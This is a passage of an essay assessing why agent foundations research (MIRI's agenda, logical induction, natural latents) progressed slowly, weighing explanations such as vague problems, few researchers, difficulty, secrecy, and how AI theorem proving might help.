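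Most of the statements Rice and Manheim collected from MIRI's staff are versions of the deconfusion argument. Ngo's criticism mostly does not apply to it. Demski wrote in 2018, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and explained that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that. Shah's criticism does apply, because he thinks a theory that is clearer but not exact will be too far from real systems to help align them. Ngo separately objected that machine learning research also makes people less confused about minds and might do so faster.

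The last two arguments both require an exact theory, but they differ in how many agents it has to cover. To build an agent from the ground up, people need a theory that lets them understand at least one advanced AI system well enough to foresee how it will act. For the prediction argument, the theory must do this for every AI system, including those that developers train by methods nobody understands.

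It is easy to write a short program and be sure that it will never print a 0, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program. Similarly, people who have to judge another company's agent don't have the builder's option of choosing a design they are able to check.

The theorem doesn't refute the prediction argument, because supporters want only rough forecasts. John Wentworth, who is working toward a theory that could provide them, compares it to statistical mechanics, with which physicists can predict a gas's pressure even though they can't follow every molecule. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made this argument, although some critics seem to have thought MIRI was making it. Demski does expect that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. That would meet the third test, but it would do little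 for safety if developers had already built powerful systems another way.

A result may count as a success under one of these arguments and a failure under another. Logical induction is useful under the first and probably the second, because it gives people an exact definition to use when reasoning about uncertainty in mathematics. It doesn't meet the third, since its algorithm is too slow to build an agent from, and it provides no forecasts about anyone else's systems. Rice and Manheim note that supporters sometimes used several arguments or left it unclear which one they meant. The 2014 agenda asked for "satisfactory" answers, a word that would have been hard to define without first deciding what the answers were for.

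### Whether experiments would help

Alex Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the field studies something in the real world, as science does, but almost entirely by proving theorems, so it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Altair compares asking its researchers for an experiment to asking them why they haven't soldered a prototype.

Altair thinks the study of agency doesn't need experiments the way chemistry does, where everyday observations fit many theories of matter. On this view, people already know the laws that AI systems follow, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but don't understand their consequences. For example, they don't know how many such systems would exhibit instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as resources. The answers already follow from what people know, just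 as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. Altair adds that powerful agents don't exist yet, that creating one as an experiment would be too dangerous, and that current AI models don't show the behaviour in question. A defence of the field posted under *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* makes a similar point, that nobody can do empirical work on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

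The longest reply to Altair points out that scientists often study things they haven't found, such as a superconductor that works at room temperature. It also says researchers could test their theories today on humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and on current AI models, which anyone can experiment on cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous systems, which may resemble both. The critic adds that some facts about agency are missing. People behave like agents in only some respects, and no theorem about agents in general can show which ones.

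Altair's own examples support the critic here. Altair writes that nuclear physicists got their first detonations mostly right on the first try, and that cosmologists worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it. But the physicists had spent years measuring nuclear reactions in laboratories before they built a bomb, and cosmologists have telescopes. Both groups based their claims about unobserved events on theories they had tested against things they could observe.

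In later comments on *Agent foundations*, Altair explained that "experiments" didn't mean all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether an assumption matches the world, and plans to look for concrete applications once a theory makes strong claims. More than three years of work haven't produced such a theory, and Altair wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. The goal is still a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

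After this clarification, the main disagreement is whether experiments can help before there is a theory to test. Another commenter gave a reason to think they can. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this from the branching networks that carry resources through the body. They knew what to derive because Kleiber had measured it. If agency has regularities like this, observation may be the quickest way to learn what a theory should explain.

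### A prediction about language models

One commenter compared agent foundations to string theory because both study extreme cases that nobody can observe. The commenter doubted that either makes testable predictions about less extreme cases, and asked for one from agent foundations. Cole Wyeth offered the prediction that a language model could, with no extra training, do reasonably well at Solomonoff's task of predicting the output of randomly chosen programs. Wyeth reported that models apparently can do this.

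He also mentioned Peter Bloem's finding that first training a model on similar data makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth took the two results as loose evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor when they learn from the text in their context window.

The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the theory. But "reasonably well" doesn't specify a score, and someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might also have expected a model trained on huge amounts of text and code to be good at spotting patterns. The prediction also concerns the oldest part of the theory, which covers prediction but not action. Wyeth said that the intuition behind it might be better called "learning foundations". To test the newer work, someone would have to use it to predict how a system chooses between actions or reasons about a copy of itself.

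### When everyone agrees that someone got it right

Alex Altair has also suggested that success in this field may not depend on prediction. In an online dialogue, Altair and Elizabeth compare agent foundations with chaos theory. Altair thinks chaos theory's main contribution may have been to explain which systems can be predicted, and so why nobody tries, for instance, to forecast the weather a year ahead. Elizabeth hopes chaos theory does more than this. Altair expects that if agent foundations succeeds, it will be because someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it agrees it is right. Altair says this is largely what happened with Turing machines and Claude Shannon's definition of information.

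Altair also admits that people can feel less confused while believing things that make no sense, so agreement needs other support. Shannon's definition came with theorems that engineers could use. His theory implies that, on the noisy line that flips 10% of the bits sent along it, no code can reliably carry more than about 0.53 bits of message for each bit sent, and that some codes come as close to this limit as you like. An engineer could compare any code with that number. Agent foundations has no similar standard for the design of an agent. Altair answered "Oh, no" when Elizabeth asked whether the field was yet reducing anyone's confusion.

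### Remembering the successes

Both sides appeal to the history of science. The critic who replied at length in *Agent foundations* argues that this history misleads people because they remember only the mathematics that turned out to be useful. For example, Einstein supposedly said that if observations had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. We repeat the story because he was right, and people who were just as confident about elegant theories that failed are harder to remember.

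In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid that filled space. Different knots would be different elements, and an atom would be stable because its knot couldn't come undone. His colleague Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots to support the theory. The theory was wrong about atoms, and the fluid doesn't exist, but Tait's tables helped to found knot theory, which is still an active branch of mathematics. Judging only by the mathematics, Tait would have seen steady progress the whole time.

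Another commenter replied with a list of ideas that people reached largely by thinking, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's account of motion and Erwin Schrödinger's proposal that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. The commenter argued that people forget most experiments too, so a low success rate isn't a reason to reject the approach if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that failed experiments are useful because they eliminate wrong ideas, and that scientists checked the listed ideas against observations before accepting them.

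A list of successes doesn't show how often an approach works, because it leaves out how many people tried. But it does refute the claim that thinking without new data never produces a fundamental idea. It can also show what kept the successful people from going wrong. Einstein's theory made predictions about starlight and Turing's definition agreed with Church's, while Kelvin's theory of atoms had neither kind of support.

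The critic also quoted Ngo's 2018 doubts about formalising intelligence, and Ngo replied that he had changed his mind. He now holds a view very close to the realism about rationality he once criticised, and thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He linked to his reasons instead of arguing for them in the reply. His change of mind shows at least that someone who had thought carefully about the case against an exact theory could later reject that case.

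Computation isn't the only intuitive idea that people have made exact, since Shannon did the same for information. But nobody has a comparable definition of fitness in terms of an animal's traits. Computation and information don't depend on physical details. A calculation is the same on paper or in a computer, whereas a thick coat makes an animal fitter in the Arctic and less fit in a desert. Altair thinks agency is like computation in this respect. That may be true of what all agents have in common, but how well an agent performs depends heavily on its surroundings, as fitness does.

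### No middle position

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts, Fernand0 argues that a compromise many people would accept, continuing agent foundations but with more contact with experiments, is meaningless. Future textbooks will either contain a self-contained theory of agency or they won't. If they do, the theory won't need experiments, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of what is computable. If they don't, researchers should drop the idea of a general theory and do experiments on whatever real questions are left.

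Fernand0 illustrates the second possibility with someone in the early 1800s who wants to explain blueness in general, including the blue of lapis lazuli and the sky, and the use of blue as a symbol of death in German Romanticism. Scientists later explained the stone and the sky with two unrelated theories, neither of which helps explain the symbolism. "Agency" could likewise turn out to cover several things that need separate explanations.

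Another post in the sequence, *Bunk in AF*, describes two hypothetical people who agree that much of agent foundations is bunk and that some of it would be more valuable with experiments. Alice believes in the field, but she expects most early attempts to fail and thinks some of the failures would make good experimental research outside it. Bob thinks there is no such field and wants to rescue the useful parts by making them empirical. Their agreement therefore reveals little about what either believes. The same is true of the complaint that the problems were vague. Soares could accept it because he thought stating the problems was much of the work, while Ngo in 2018 could take the vagueness as a sign that there was nothing exact to state.

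Fernand0 may be right that the field will end up with one of two textbooks, but researchers don't yet know which one they are helping to write. Experiments could help them find out, even if the finished theory never mentions any. If very different systems, such as people and language models, followed the same regularities when they pursue goals, that would be a reason to look for a common theory. If every regularity held for only one kind of system, agency would look more like blueness and less like something with an exact theory.

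A commenter on Fernand0's argument objected that a theory meant to solve alignment has to describe the AI systems that exist. Fernand0 replied that some agents might be more powerful than today's but simpler in structure, and so easier to understand. Chemists can make simple materials without being able to characterise every molecule. This reply repeats the argument from precise specification, and it works only if someone builds the simple agents. If developers keep training large neural networks instead, researchers will also have to show that the theory applies to those.

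## Competing explanations for the slow progress

Vague problems could have slowed agent foundations, but so could a shortage of researchers, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's secrecy. Comparing the six lines of research gives some idea of how much the vagueness mattered.

| Research | Formal statement before the answer? | Agreed test of success? | Did the statement capture the original question? | Still open |
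|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a successor | Yes, for the obstacle | For failure but not for success | In part: the 2025 theorems concern motives for self-modification, not proofs of safety | Agents with limited computing power |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | No | No, only a list of desirable properties | In part: the guarantees concern the long run | What to believe at a given time |
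| Agents that predict each other | Almost | Almost: nobody defined a "reasonably large" class | In part: the players must share an oracle | Agents with limited time and memory |
| Decision theory | Only for programs that read each other's code | Only for those programs | No: the programs never consider what would happen if they acted differently | Logical counterfactuals |
| Embedded agency | Only for the shutdown button | Five conditions for the button, some of them disputed | Disputed | Most of the 2018 survey |
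| Learning theory | Yes, once Kosoy had restated the questions | Yes, a regret bound | In part: the hypotheses are still simple | Traps, and a rich enough prior |

None of the six formal statements captured everything people had wanted to know. The cases differ more in what researchers had before they started. Anyone could check whether a proposed class of strategies met Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but there is still no similar condition for logical counterfactuals.

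Exact questions didn't always get quick answers. Researchers took only a few years to find programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, but the grain of truth problem stayed open for more than twenty. Logical induction, probably the field's best-known result, answered a question that nobody had stated exactly. It is also hard to learn much from these six cases, because people tend to state questions exactly when they already understand a good deal about them, and those questions may be easier anyway.

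### Guideposts

If badly posed problems slowed the work, we would expect researchers to have had trouble telling which way was forward. In 2018 Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, came close to saying that they did. He described new projects, begun the year before, in which staff built software to test their intuitions, and wrote that this work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than the 2014 agenda did. MIRI had previously needed new researchers whose taste in problems was extremely close to its own, and could now relax that requirement.

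Soares was recruiting engineers for the new projects at the time, so he had a reason to describe them favourably. In December 2019, MIRI quoted him as feeling less confused each week, though he had expected exciting results sooner (MIRI, 2019). A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

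Work that seemed to have better guideposts was no more successful, which weakens the case that poorly posed problems were the main obstacle. But the guideposts may not have been very good. Soares had mostly described a feeling of becoming less confused, which turned out to be a poor sign of whether the project would succeed. MIRI kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

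### Too few researchers

Very few people have worked on these problems. MIRI was founded in 2000 but began full-time technical research only in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Soares thought $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its goal, though MIRI made up the difference by late December.

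MIRI's growth is evidence against the explanation that too few people worked on these problems, because a bigger staff should then have produced more. Its research team doubled in the two years to the end of 2019, reaching 20 people, including one due to start in February. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about four and a half times as much as in 2015. But logical induction came before most of this growth, in 2016, when the budget was about $2 million, and in 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about.

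However, MIRI's largest focus in those years was the newer, software-based work, so the growth doesn't show what 20 people working on agent foundations would have achieved. The public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, and very few people produced it.

The shortage of researchers may also have been partly a result of how the problems were posed. Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI would put any money beyond its $3–4 million budget into prizes for open technical questions, and that it would like to spend $5 million on them. Prizes are a good way to get help from strangers, but with or without a prize, somebody has to be able to recognise a correct answer. MIRI's researchers could work on the economists' grain of truth problem without sharing the economists' taste, whereas Soares wrote that MIRI had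 only known how to speed up its own research with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

Some people who know the field well doubt that recruiting would help much even now. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post, describes mathematicians who fear that AI will take their jobs, and commenters discussed whether some of them could work on alignment instead. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction" who has since left MIRI, replied that he didn't think you could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". He guessed that few people are willing to stay with a large unresolved question for years, but said he might be deluded. He also thought that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

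If Benson-Tilsen is right, adding mathematicians won't help much until someone finds a way to explain what they should work on. Kosoy's programme seems to be an exception. It has more open problems than researchers, and a shortage of people and money probably limits it.

### Hard problems

Another commenter in that discussion thought many of the problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agreed. The commenter considered them hard because programs are so complicated and varied that it is difficult to prove anything about them in general. Researchers in computability theory make progress by choosing areas with enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, as in the work on trusting a successor.

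If difficulty was the main cause of the slow progress, even precisely stated questions should have stayed open for a long time or had discouraging answers. Some, including the grain of truth problem, did stay open for a long time. Others had discouraging answers, such as Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem and Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results. The field is probably hard, given how many negative results it has near its starting point.

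But this explanation doesn't always compete with the complaint about posing, because stating the problem may be the hard part, in which case the difficulty explains why it stayed badly posed. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was counterlogicals (logical counterfactuals). These concern things that don't exist, so even listing the properties they should have takes philosophical work. For logical induction, researchers needed years to arrive at a criterion, and could then use a century-old fixed-point theorem to show that prices satisfying it exist.

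### Secrecy

The field may have looked slow because results were hidden. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them. But secrecy would mainly explain an appearance of slowness after 2018, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had already found limited progress in 2016. MIRI warned in 2020 that its published work was unrepresentative, but its largest private project was the one that had failed. We might also expect some hidden results to have come out since, but the only specific hidden success that Soares has mentioned is his solution to the original tiling problem.

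Secrecy may have slowed the research itself, though. One of several reasons Soares gave for the policy was that nobody could predict which insights about alignment would also make AI more powerful. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks a computer's rounding errors without making it faster, or probability theory, which was central to the invention of modern machine learning. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything.

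He expected this to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, persuade donors, and get feedback from scientists elsewhere. Losing feedback could do a lot of harm in a field with so few other checks. For example, others could find what was missing from Leike and colleagues' solution to the grain of truth problem only because they had published it.

### Changes of direction

Researchers also kept moving to other work. In May 2016 MIRI decided to split its research between the 2014 agenda and a new one on machine learning, and in 2017 it started the software projects. Abram Demski reported in 2019 that he had shifted from classical decision theory toward learning theory, the approach Kosoy uses. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

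The Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time. He had been out of work for over a month and hadn't found funding.

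Changes like these certainly delayed the field. But MIRI's leaders gave up on the work largely because it was slow, so their departure can't explain why it was slow to begin with. They were also judging it against a deadline. In late 2023 the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in nine years. A branch of mathematics that produced one important result every few years would normally be doing well, but it would look hopeless to someone who needed a complete theory within nine.

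During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone asked which of its past projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had led to essentially nothing.

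That is a reasonable defence of paying for the team's work, since the point of deconfusion is to change how people think. But ideas can be influential and wrong, so it doesn't fully explain how MIRI could tell. The employee added that smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than larger or vaguer ones. This is only an impression and covers all of MIRI's work, but it is what we would expect if vagueness hindered research.

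### What AI theorem proving suggests

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which gives another way to compare these explanations. They should speed up agent foundations a great deal if progress was slow because the theorems were hard to prove, and less if the main difficulty was deciding what to prove.

Well-posed problems have certainly helped mathematicians. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory with heavy use of AI, gives the example of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, since disproved, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Every problem on such a list has a statement that people can give to a machine. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz observed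 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier is asking the right question and letting the model work.

Reports from agent foundations were much less encouraging at first. In a March 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, someone who works with the researcher David Lorell called AI models "Google Search Plus Plus". This person said the models could find a known fact, write useful code, and occasionally finish a technical proof by combining several known facts, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. When someone later asked about two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, the answer was that they were better at what earlier models could already do, but it was too soon to say more.

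Since then Lorell has used AI to prove a theorem that he and his collaborator John Wentworth had failed to prove. The theorem is part of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would tend to summarise the world in the same ways. If a room has two good thermometers, then once you know the room's temperature, neither reading helps you predict the other. Once you have one reading, the other adds very little to what you know about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these properties a natural latent.

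Some natural latents involve chance, while others are fixed functions of the observations. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that those of the fixed type are approximately unique, which is useful if you want different minds to agree on them. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever there is a good latent that involves chance, there is also a fixed one that is nearly as good. In the version that Lorell eventually proved, X and Y are any two observations with finitely many possible values. There is always a function Γ of X and Y such that, for every variable V,

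I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)].

Here I(A;B|D) is the information that A gives about B once you know D, and H(A|B) is how uncertain you remain about A once you know B. Each side adds up the ways a latent falls short. C is a single number that works for every X and Y.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months looking for one themselves. When they announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they said they had been "bottlenecked pretty hard" on the problem. They thought C could be 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

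A year later, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presented a new proof, found after about a month of trying different ways to use AI models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gave C = 1771, which readers soon lowered in several steps to below 7 with help from AI. Another calculation showed that C must be greater than 2. One reader had already written the conjecture in Lean without using AI, and Lorell's proof settled that version too, which makes it very unlikely that the AI had proved something other than what people meant.

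Finding a proof was clearly the obstacle in this case, and AI removed it. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. But in both cases the researchers already knew what they wanted to prove. I know of no comparable AI result on logical counterfactuals or on what it means for a successor to serve your goals, and it isn't clear what statement anyone could give a machine to prove on either problem.

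It is also unclear how much the theorem about latents will help. Lorell did not know whether the proof was difficult because a theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, and wanted a simpler proof that people could learn from. One contributor who had used a lot of computing on the problem doubted that it mattered much to the wider work on natural abstractions.

### Why the test isn't clean

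AI may also help people state problems. The contributor who doubted the theorem's importance disliked that it adds all the errors together. They wanted a stronger version, in which Γ must separate X from Y at least as well as V does and only the other errors may grow by a constant factor. Another reader's AI system, Claude Opus 5, found a counterexample to this version.

Suppose X is a random bit sent over a line, and Y is the bit that arrives, which is wrong 10% of the time. Let V be a copy of X 1% of the time and blank otherwise. V removes 1% of the information that X and Y share, and its other errors total only about 0.005 bits. But a fixed function Γ can't do something just 1% of the time. If Γ doesn't depend on the data, it removes none of the shared information and so fails the condition. Any other Γ has errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times those of V. The ratio grows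 without limit as V copies X less often, so no constant can bound it.

The contributor agreed that the stronger version was false and started looking for a weaker one. This is the builder-and-breaker method that Demski recommended for deconfusion, with AI as the breaker. If researchers can find out in an afternoon whether a definition has the consequences they hoped for, they can try many more definitions. AI could therefore speed up agent foundations even if the difficulty of posing its problems well had held the field back.

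AI systems can also write problems. During work on the guide *Math for AI safety*, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, now in a public repository for mathematicians. Such a repository could easily fill up with exact questions that don't matter, so its value depends on whether the answers change how anyone thinks about agents. Resolution expects judging which questions matter to be harder to automate than proving. Its founders suggest that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and say that AI still lacks the best researchers' sense of which theorems are worth proving.

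The comparison with the rest of mathematics isn't quite fair either, because famous problems attract far more attention and computing power than a conjecture from a small field. We also don't know how often AI fails. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solutions, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. These systems have also been available for only a few months, so researchers in agent foundations may not have tried them on much yet.

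Agent foundations is gaining funding and researchers at the same time as AI is improving. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced a group that includes Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The group is working on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and plans to recruit more researchers. Resolution as a whole hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If the team makes rapid progress, it will be hard to tell how much is due to AI rather than to the added funding and researchers. Gillen is unsure how much AI will help but thinks it is worth trying.

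A better test would use exact questions the field already has, such as whether the technical condition in the Self-AIXI proof holds, or how small C can be. If AI systems settle most of these in the next year or two and researchers are still no closer to an account of logical counterfactuals, it would be hard to blame the lack of progress on the difficulty of proving theorems.
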